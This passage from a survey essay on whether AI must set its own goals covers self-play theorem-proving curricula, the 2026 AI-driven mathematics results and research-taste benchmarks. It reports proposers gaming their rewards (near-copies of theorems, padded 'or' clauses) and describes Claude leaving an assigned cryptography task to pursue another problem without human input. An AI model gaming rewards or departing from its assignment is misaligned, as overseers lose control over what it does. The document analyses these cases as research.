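$C$ is the number of proof attempts so far, $R_0$ the share proved at the start, and $A$ the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ determine when and how quickly the curve rises. With the conjecturer and guide, the fitted ceiling was 7% higher than with reinforcement learning alone. The full method proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never proved. The full method had made about twice as many attempts by then, but the baseline's curve had largely flattened.

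After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had also proved more of the theorems than a version almost a hundred times its size. The comparison favoured the small model, which had practised on these theorems for the whole run, while the large model had only four tries at each.

The more useful results come from taking the method apart:

| Version | Conjecturer sees the targets | Guide | Conjecturer learns | Result |
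|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling 67.1% |
| Without the guide | Yes | No | Yes | Fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | Not needed | No | Above the baseline, below both versions above |
| Without targets | No | No | Yes | No better than the baseline |

Without targets, the conjecturer still wrote many theorems that were hard but not impossible for the solver, which was all it was rewarded for. Practising on them didn't help the solver prove any more of the theorems on the list.

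Without the guide, the conjecturer supplied more usable problems than the full method did, but the solver learned less from them. After about four million attempts, the new theorems turned into long strings of alternatives joined by "or". Such statements made up under 10% of the human targets but well over 80% of the new problems, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. A claim of the form "A or B or C" is true if any of its parts is, so padding a provable statement with alternatives presumably makes it harder to handle without making it more instructive. By contrast, for one target about the lengths of sides, the guided conjecturer wrote a version that assumed which side was longer. This was a useful step toward the target because one case of the target's proof needs that assumption.

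The frozen conjecturer didn't drift because it wasn't learning, but it kept writing the same kinds of problems, and the solver soon mastered them. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, also uses a fixed model to write variants of a problem.

### How much the comparison can bear

The version without targets also lacks the guide, so it is fairer to compare it with the version that lacks only the guide than with the full method. In both versions, the conjecturer is rewarded only for difficulty, writes the same number of problems per unsolved theorem, and trains the same kind of solver. They differ in whether the conjecturer is told which theorem its problems should help solve, and nearly all of the benefit depends on that information. Even a conjecturer that never learned did better with targets than one that learned without them.

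This is also some of the best evidence against Clune's doubts about distant targets. The solver had failed every attempt at these theorems, so its scores on them gave it nothing to learn from. But a target expressed in language gives a proposer much more information than a score does, so the conjecturer could still write useful intermediate problems by reading the target and simplifying it.

However, a defender of statement 3 could reasonably reply that the experiment counted only proofs of the theorems on the list. If the free conjecturer had taught the solver excellent mathematics that those proofs didn't need, that would not have counted. A fair trial would also test both solvers on theorems that neither method had aimed at.

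The free conjecturer was also hardly a test of curiosity, because its only standard was difficulty, which is a poor measure of what makes mathematics interesting. Bailey and colleagues didn't test a guide that rewarded clear and elegant theorems without reference to any target. That would be a better test of self-set goals, and it might have prevented the strings of alternatives.

The experiments also have more ordinary limits. They covered only one subject and one size of model, and the solver practised on the human theorems in every version, so no version was entirely free of human goals. The ceilings are estimates, and the fitted value shifted by about 1.1% when the researchers dropped data at random. The 1.6-point gap between the versions with and without a guide is therefore only just large enough to take seriously, though the guided version's lead throughout training is some further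 evidence for it. The benefit from the targets is much larger.

People also helped shape the guide. During a long trial run, the researchers noted flaws in the conjecturer's output and rewrote the guide's instructions until the flaws went away. They expect harder problems to need a guide that learns, because the intermediate problems that are useful change as the solver improves.

### Human examples and documents

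Other researchers sustained self-play with less human data. Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, adds a small pool of human examples to R-Zero. The pool is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The proposer sees zero to five of these examples before writing a question, and the solver trains on both the new questions and the human ones. For comparison, General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole collection.

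SPICE gives the proposer documents instead of questions. The model reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question whose answer is in the text, and then has to answer it without seeing the passage. Given a passage about the solar system early in training, the model asked for the diameter of the Moon. Given the same passage later, it described an alien planet with perfect eclipses and asked how far away its star must be, which takes some geometry to answer.

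Averages over nine tests of maths and general reasoning, as Yu and colleagues report them, put the methods side by side:

| Method | Human material used in self-play or training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
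| General-Reasoner | 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the smaller model, no other method matched training on a large supply of human-written questions. The larger model did slightly better with a twentieth of those questions plus ones it wrote itself than with the full supply. R-Few also kept the length and variety of its questions steady, whereas both had collapsed in R-Zero.

The reason R-Few works is less clear. The solver trains directly on the human questions, and correct answers to these get extra weight, so some of the gain may come from practising on good questions rather than from steering the proposer. Yu and colleagues did find that human questions from one subject mostly improved the model in that subject, while maths questions helped more widely. They see the choice of questions as a way for developers to control what a self-training model becomes good at.

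Liu and colleagues removed the documents to see what they contributed. Qwen3-4B then scored 40.7% on a different set of eleven tests, compared with 43.9% with documents. The researchers' explanation is that when the proposer and solver are the same model, the proposer can only ask about what the solver has already learned, unless it is given a document.

The documents set no target for the SPICE proposer, and nobody told it which questions would be useful later, so it remained at grade 3. The full SPICE method still scored 44.9% on the eleven tests, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero. The proposer gained information about the world from people. *Dr. Zero* (2026), a method for training models that look things up with a search tool, gives its models outside information in a similar way. It reports results as good as or better than those of strong models trained on human questions.

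Even much stronger proposers seem to need outside material to produce varied tasks. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models for 1,000 tasks each, without examples, and estimated how many distinct kinds of task each set contained. The most varied sets came from DeepSeek-V4, with the equivalent of 12 kinds, and GPT-5.5, with 11. When the prompts drew on a whole pool of human tasks, the figure rose to 29, more than the 20 in the human sample. Human examples can therefore widen the range of tasks a proposer writes, as well as pull it towards what people have already done.

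### Rewarding a problem for what it teaches

A more direct solution is to reward problems that help. One could train a copy of the solver on each batch of new problems, test it, and pay the proposer for the improvement, but all that extra training is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the benefit from gradients instead. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the network's parameters to make it better at a particular problem. If a new problem would change the solver in the same direction as a reference problem that people care about, practising the first should help with the second. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions,

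$$r=\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}}).$$

A problem scores 1 if training on it would change the solver in the same direction as training on the reference, 0 if the two directions are at right angles, and below 0 if it would undo progress on the reference. The measure therefore distinguishes between equally hard problems that receive the same usual reward.

In the first test, the model wrote and solved Python exercises as in Absolute Zero, but the reference was a set of 32 human-written maths problems with solutions. These served only to guide the curriculum. The proposer never saw them, and the solver never practised on them. Average scores were 1.5 points higher in coding (58.4%) and 2.7 points higher in maths (50.4%) than with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward.

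Some of that lead comes from extra computing. Comparing gradients takes time, so a CompassPlay run used about 95 hours of processor time instead of 71. When both methods had used about 69 hours, CompassPlay was ahead by only 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in maths, and its maths results varied by several points between runs. In maths, training the proposer with the difficulty reward produced 47.7%, no better than the 48.0% from a single run in which the proposer earned no reward.

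The second test used the 3,323 Lean theorems again, but this time each new theorem started from one the solver had already proved, and the old theorem's proof was the reference. The proposer could see the old theorem and soon learned to copy it with different names, since training on a copy moves the solver in almost exactly the reference direction. By the 75th round, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near-copies.

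The remedy was to multiply the reward by a measure of novelty, $1-J$, where $J$ is the overlap in wording between the new theorem and the old one. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.9 then earns 0.09, while a fresh theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.2 earns 0.4. The share of copies fell below 0.5%. The corrected method needed 40% less processor time to prove as many theorems as were proved with the difficulty reward in 150 rounds. After 150 rounds, however, it had proved 2,031 theorems, only slightly more than the 2,010 proved with the difficulty reward. Each of these results comes from a single run.

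Rewarding novelty alone got rid of the copies, but the solver proved about eight fewer theorems on average than with the difficulty reward. With alignment and novelty rewarded together, it proved about 14 more. There are endless ways for a theorem to be new without being useful, just as there are endless new places to reach in novelty search when the maze has no outer walls.

### Human anchors or weak proposers?

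These results suggest that self-play may need some human-written material. The conjecturer without targets made no progress, and R-Zero's questions grew longer and more alike, while adding a few thousand human questions or a collection of documents improved results. A larger proposer is not an easy substitute. When Liu and colleagues used a fixed proposer with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B improved less than it did with SPICE. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with the fixed proposer than with R-Zero, in which the model wrote its own questions.

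Alternatively, these proposers may just not have been very good. The solvers had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. It is unclear whether size alone would help. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 to a 14-billion-parameter one, but R-Zero, R-Few and SPICE all added fewer points to Qwen3-8B than to Qwen3-4B. The proposers were also trained with crude rewards, and small changes to the reward affected the results. When Liu and colleagues ran SPICE with four different rewards, average scores ranged from 40.7% with Absolute Zero's formula to 44.9% with one that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time.

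*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the second reading its strongest support. The system it describes uses no human examples or documents. When the solver fails, a separate model compares the failed attempt with one that reached the most common answer and looks for the first step where they differ. It records the cause in general terms, such as forgetting to check when two sides of an inequality can be equal. The proposer then writes questions about causes that recur, and focuses less on a cause once the solver's answers to those questions agree. It also writes some questions of its own choosing, which can reveal unrecorded weaknesses.

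On Qwen3-8B, this system scored 57.4% on the nine tests. Wei and colleagues list 55.1% for R-Few with 1% human data and 53.9% for SPICE. With 5% human data, R-Few scored 56.7%. So a proposer can do without human anchors during self-play if it has better information about what the solver needs. However, the model that diagnoses the mistakes had already been trained extensively, so the system did not rely entirely on its own resources.

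The evidence best fits a view between the two. A proposer needs more information than how often the solver fails, and at present human material is an easily available source of it. A target theorem, a document and a diagnosis of past mistakes can each provide this information, and only the theorem specifies what the training is for. It is therefore doubtful that human material is indispensable. The evidence also doesn't support statement 3, because adding a human target never hindered the solver in these experiments, and the benefit of self-play disappeared in the one test that hid the target from the proposer.

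These experiments depend on being able to check answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that systems improve themselves most where the check is strongest. It ranks formal proof as the strongest check and a model's opinion of its own work as the weakest. It treats choosing what is worth checking as a separate problem that better verifiers don't solve. For example, Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but can't determine whether it is worth knowing, which is another instance of the verifier gap. In the experiments that people steered, they had already decided what was worth checking through their targets and references.

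No one has had people write problems for a particular learner and change them as it improved. General-Reasoner comes closest, but its 232,000 questions were a fixed collection from the web. In the Lean experiment, over 1,000 targets stayed unproved throughout, and the method asked for one new theorem for each of them in each of 200 rounds, or more than 200,000 theorems. At ten minutes each, one person would need over 16 years of full-time work to write them. A good teacher might help the solver as much with only a few hundred well-chosen theorems, but none of these experiments tested that at equal cost.

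## Systems that have outdone human experts, and who set their goals

The self-play experiments used models too weak to compete with a good mathematician, but other systems have outdone the best human experts in at least one domain. Nobody ran these systems twice with different goals, so their results can't show whether people or machines choose goals better. They do test a narrower version of statement 3, that an AI has to choose its own goals to outdo experts at anything.

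### Board games

AlphaGo's goal was to win at Go, and the rules of the game decide who has won. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained it first on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then by self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, though it also had a better network.

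Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*, then used almost the same method for three games. Their program, AlphaZero, has a neural network that looks at a position and gives each possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$. It also gives the position a value $v$ between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Training repeats three steps:

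1. Before each move, the program looks ahead along 800 lines of play, guided by the network, and works out the share $\pi_a$ of those lines that begin with move $a$.
2. It chooses its moves according to these shares, plays both sides until the game ends, and records the result $z$ as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a,$$

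plus a small term that discourages extreme connection strengths.

The first part penalises bad forecasts of the result. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the penalty is $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$. The second part moves the network's initial move probabilities towards the results of the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 30% but 600 of the 800 lines searched began with it, training pushes the probability towards 75%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

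In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6.

The designers' goal enters this procedure only through $z$. They didn't tell the program to control the centre of the board, and they didn't choose its opponents, which improved as it did. This is grade 2 of goal autonomy. The ability is narrow, since each game needed its own network and the method relied on exact rules that let a computer play millions of games and score each one without error.

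### Proofs and programs with a score

AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics, with Lean in place of the rules of the game. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) started with about a million problems written by people. A language model translated them into some 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of one problem. Many translations were wrong, but the system could still learn from them because it tried both to prove and to disprove each statement.

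For the hardest problems, AlphaProof practised on variants, such as special cases and simpler versions. It learned from the ones it could solve and then returned to the original problem. People chose the original problems, and a machine generated the variants.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A second program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, far longer than the contestants had, and people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof had not yet surpassed the best students, let alone professional mathematicians.

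FunSearch produced a result that was new to mathematicians. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*, applied it to the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and FunSearch found a collection of 512 with no set, while the largest previously known had 496.

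FunSearch did this by evolving programs. People wrote a fixed program that added cards in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a set. A language model wrote and rewrote only the short function that assigned the priorities, and each version's score was the size of the final collection. FunSearch kept many programs in separate groups, so a promising line of programs could survive while another scored higher.

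Its successor AlphaEvolve can change whole programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on more than 50 mathematical problems, most of which came from the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record was 49, which came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

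AlphaEvolve is more general than AlphaZero, and Google used it to schedule work in its data centres. But it works only on problems where somebody can write a program that scores the answers.

### An algorithm that nobody had asked for

In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models went much further. One of the first results concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, and the one for finding the shortest route between every pair of places in a network of $n$ places takes about $n^3$. After decades of small improvements, many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used these assumptions to argue that other problems were hard too.

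Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refuted both the 3SUM and APSP conjectures. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a simplified and strengthened version of Claude's algorithm, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM algorithm saves only about 1% of the steps, even assuming no extra overhead. The result matters because it removes an apparent barrier.

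The core of the algorithm is a shortcut for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Let $X$ have $N$ rows and $D$ columns and $Y$ have $D$ rows and $N$ columns, with $D$ much smaller than $N$. Their product has $N^2$ entries, each a sum of $D$ products. Suppose someone wants only $N^2/\sqrt D$ of these entries.

| Method | Approximate number of steps | With $D=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate each wanted entry separately | $N^2\sqrt D$ | $10N^2$ |
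| Calculate the whole product by a fast method | $N^2$ | $N^2$ |
| The new algorithm | $N^2/D^{0.063}$ | $0.75N^2$ |

The guarantee in the last row applies only if $N$ is at least $D^{18}$, which is $10^{36}$ in this example, so the algorithm has no immediate practical use. It starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and leaves out operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Other researchers had already found ways to convert 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into a problem of this kind, mostly to show that this problem was hard. Once it had a faster algorithm, their conversions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and the shortest-path problem too.

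This is a good example of statement 2, that nobody can list the stepping stones in advance. The people who built these connections were working towards the opposite conclusion. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar shortcuts with other matrix methods and failed.

How Claude came to the problem also bears on statement 3. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to investigate open problems in cryptography. One of them involved constructions whose security depends on a certain network problem being hard in typical cases. Claude's task was to verify and improve these constructions, but, according to the paper's note on methods, it "instead developed this algorithm", first for typical cases and then for the worst case. The session produced 16 million tokens (pieces of text) without any human input.

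The first step still served the assignment, since testing the assumption behind a construction is one way to check it. The second step is harder to explain that way, because an algorithm for typical cases would already have undermined the constructions. Claude went on to the worst case, a question that the employee hadn't asked, though computer scientists had been asking it for decades. That part of the session is closer to grade 3.

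A defender of statement 3 can therefore cite this as a case where a machine achieved more by leaving its assigned goal. But nobody reported how Claude does when given the 3SUM problem directly, so the case doesn't show that leaving the goal was necessary. The note also doesn't describe how Anthropic trained the model.

Other computer scientists could learn from the algorithm. Six weeks after the paper appeared, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave a different fast method for lists of whole numbers. It also extended the method to the question of whether any $k$ numbers add up to zero, and refuted the corresponding hypothesis for every odd $k$.

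### OpenAI's four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection of results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups. Most attempts presumably produced nothing worth publishing.

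People gave the AI very little guidance after setting a problem. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By contrast, OpenAI's solution a month earlier of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had taken 10,000 agents and millions of dollars, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). So for most of the October results, the model found the steps largely by itself after people chose the problem.

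The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI selected the problems or trained the model, though it mentions summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Many of the problems were well-known conjectures. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists several in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), including one about quantum computing that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. An organisation calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics objected, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Mathematicians had in a sense asked for it by posing the questions, but OpenAI decided to give those questions to an AI. It continued to do so after an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.

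Two of the October results beat a famous limit on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and on the multiplication of whole numbers. The best methods for both took about $n\log n$ steps. According to Aaronson, the new running time is roughly

$$n(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}.$$

Even for a signal of $2^{1000}$ samples, this would save less than one step in a trillion. As with 3SUM, the result matters because it passes a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

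OpenAI returned to the Fourier transform on 24 November with a much bigger improvement. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the result, which concerns circuits where each operation forms a weighted sum of two available values. OpenAI proved that the smallest such circuit for $n$ samples needs about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations, give or take arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, ignoring constants and those small powers, that is about 4.5 operations per sample ($\sqrt{\log_2 n}$) instead of 20 ($\log_2 n$). Someone outside the company has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof.

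The same November release settled how fast the work of multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices must grow as $n$ increases. The exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, whereas the best proven upper limit before the autumn was about 2.372. Strassen's method has an exponent of about 2.81, and applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method recursively gives about 2.79. AlphaEvolve had used a score to improve one small case, while the later model proved the best exponent any method can achieve for large matrices.

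The model could reach an unexpected answer even though the question was fixed. Aaronson and most of his colleagues had expected the opposite answer to the quantum computing question. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from 26 October, announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. That hypothesis holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve, and researchers had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. Unlike an attempt to breed a picture of a skull, a search for whether a statement is true doesn't have to favour results that resemble what people had in mind, because the answer can be yes or no.

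The model also invented concepts while pursuing goals that people had set. It proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find even slightly better approximations than a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. (A code here is a way of representing information with redundancy.) This is some evidence against the idea that new concepts require self-set goals. It is unclear whether the new code is useful for anything else, since hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when Aaronson wrote about them.

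These achievements were not limited to one company. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent of a matrix is fundamentally harder to calculate than its determinant. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$, but for large matrices the missing minus signs make the permanent much harder to calculate. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in the late 1970s. The two proofs give different lower limits on the number of operations needed, so although both companies worked on the same human question, it evidently didn't determine every step.

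### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the autumn's proofs involved more human guidance. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about how closely a smooth formula can predict the number of primes. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the estimate, the Riemann hypothesis implies that

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ of at least 2,657, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and the $\pi$ on the right is the usual 3.14. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis guarantees an error below 550. Without a proof, nobody could rule out much larger errors for bigger numbers.

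On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He says that he began the search in an easier setting, then steered it towards another that might let them combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A person therefore chose the problem and some of the most important steps. Claude contributed at least one more, but the public account isn't enough to divide the credit cleanly.

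The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day. Lean can check every step, but people still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Two organisations that support Lean mathematics endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture.

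The proof has no readable version yet. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026). The proof is a real counterpart to the imaginary drugs that work on principles no person can grasp. It is correct, but mathematicians can't yet learn much from it about why the hypothesis is true. So it counts as a superhuman achievement, but its contribution to open-endedness for a human observer is doubtful.

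An earlier attempt ended more like the 3SUM session. In August, according to Anthropic, someone asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but proved something else, which the company calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes the result as significant progress on a related problem that brought the Riemann hypothesis no closer to being solved.

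A system with a fixed target can thus produce useful by-products, as wartime radar research did when it led to the microwave oven. But someone or something has to notice their value. Claude seems to have done at least part of this in August, although its assignment was still Riemann's problem and people decided whether the new result was worth publishing.

### Rank records

Some of the autumn's progress came from existing methods. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2=x^3-2$, and number theorists look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions. One solution is $x=3$, $y=5$. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at a second point, and reflecting the second point across the x-axis gives another solution, $x=129/100$, $y=-383/1000$. Similar constructions give infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent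 solutions needed to generate infinite families like this one. The rank of this curve is 1.

*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. People had chosen the goal of finding higher ranks, and a standard calculation can verify that the solutions are independent. The searches didn't settle the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit.

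The technique is a stepping stone in the ordinary sense, and a human found it. But the same is true of Coppersmith's matrix method in the 3SUM algorithm. Human mathematicians constantly reuse each other's techniques, so it would be odd to count such reuse against machines alone. Unlike the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the rank records contain no important new idea from the machine.

### What follows from these cases

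| System or result | Who chose the target | Who found the steps | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its designers | Self-play and search | The rules of the game |
| AlphaProof | The people who wrote the problems | The system, with machine-made variants of hard problems | Lean |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Mathematicians and engineers | A language model, with selection by score | A scoring program written by people |
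| 3SUM algorithm | An employee set a related task, and Claude went beyond it | Claude, using earlier human work | Two experts and Lean |
| OpenAI's October results | OpenAI, often using well-known open problems | The model, mostly after a single prompt | Lean for many of them |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Lean |
| Elliptic-curve ranks | Number theorists | AI-assisted searches with Elkies's technique | A standard calculation |

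An AI doesn't need to set its own goals to outdo experts on a problem that someone has already stated. AlphaZero showed this in board games, and the results on the Fourier transform and the Unique Games Conjecture are examples from research. Claude left its assignment in the 3SUM work, but the question its algorithm answered was one that people had stated long before. Like the Lean experiment with target theorems, these results weaken Clune's argument about distant targets, and they do so with conjectures that experts had failed to settle for decades.

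The published methods for AlphaZero and AlphaProof describe where the practice problems came from. Neither the 3SUM paper nor OpenAI's October announcement gives this information for the models behind the 2026 results. Their training may have included problems that a model wrote for itself, perhaps without any final target. A defender could say that such training gave them their ability. That is possible, but as with Absolute Zero, the model would have supplied only the practice problems.

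The mathematical results also come from an area with an unusually good verifier. A model can try thousands of wrong ideas and submit the one that the proof checker Lean accepts. There is no comparable check on whether a new economic policy will work, or whether a theory in history is worth a decade of research. The models of 2026 are still much more general than AlphaZero, since a single model can work on both cryptography and number theory. But excelling at checkable problems doesn't guarantee that a model will excel at everything else.

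The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

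That is very fast progress, but the best of these models still fell short of a professional on almost 59% of the projects. Even success on every project would only show that AI equals a competent freelancer on these tasks. No system is yet superhuman in every area, so none of these cases refutes statement 3 in its full form.

The failures on the index don't support the claim either. Every project comes from a client who has already decided what to make, such as a design or an animation. When an agent fails, the cause is usually something other than a lack of goals. The agent may have misunderstood the request, lost track of a long job or missed a flaw that a designer would see. Better judgement about quality would help it notice such flaws, but an agent can have that judgement without choosing its own projects.

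### Who found the questions

A defender of statement 3 can reasonably reply to the mathematical results that the famous problems were themselves stepping stones, and that people found them. There are infinitely many unproved statements about numbers, and almost all of them are dull. Riemann picked out one that later mathematicians connected to a large part of number theory. Computer scientists likewise had to discover that 3SUM, a simple puzzle about adding three numbers, was related to problems in geometry and networks. When OpenAI gave its model a list of well-known conjectures, it also gave it the results of decades of human judgement about what was worth knowing.

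On this view, the systems of 2026 have been using up a stock of good questions that they didn't create. Opening a new field is different from solving its hardest problem. Somebody had to ask how much computation a problem needs before anyone could pose the questions that OpenAI's model answered. None of the autumn's results clearly opens a new field, though it is early to judge, because new fields are easier to recognise in hindsight.

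The evidence is limited in the way the reply describes, but the missing ability is good judgement about questions, and one agent can supply that judgement while another solves the questions. After Claude's algorithm appeared, Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed new problems that it raised. One is whether a computer can decide in fewer than about $n^2$ steps whether some three of $n$ points lie on a line. Another is whether the shortcut can work for more balanced networks, in which all three groups of points are about equally large. Chan and colleagues soon answered some further questions about 3SUM itself. People can keep supplying new problems in this way while the AI continues to work at grade 2.

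This arrangement could break down if people no longer understood the answers well enough to ask good follow-up questions. A mathematician can learn from a 3SUM algorithm that two experts have simplified, but would learn little from 250,000 pages of unreadable argument. OpenAI describes its October manuscripts on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and other subjects as "raw research data", and it has asked outside experts to organise groups to try to understand them. If that work falls too far behind, people may have to choose between slower progress and letting machines propose the next questions. The second option would help only if the machines had a good sense of which questions are worth pursuing, and proving theorems that people chose doesn't test that.

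## Tests of how well AI systems choose what to work on

Several tests published in the second half of 2026 are meant to measure whether AI systems have a good sense of which research is worth doing, which researchers usually call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. *TastyBench* compares choosing a problem to deciding which mountain to climb, and making the later choices to deciding how to climb it.

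A system may be good at pursuing a goal but bad at choosing one, or the reverse. Statement 3 is that an AI must choose its own goals, but the most impressive results so far are in pursuing goals that have already been chosen.

### Experiments on a given problem

TasteVal measures how well a model designs experiments once people have given it a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks that resemble work at AI companies, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second model writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the result, and the tested model then decides what to try next. The second model is always Claude Opus 4.8, so that differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100 AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

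For comparison, 24 researchers attempted the tasks under the same limits and with the same AI programmer, at least two of them on each task. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject beforehand. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the expert baseline. Their main measure is

$$M=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}},$$

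where each $C$ is the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, $M$ is 2.

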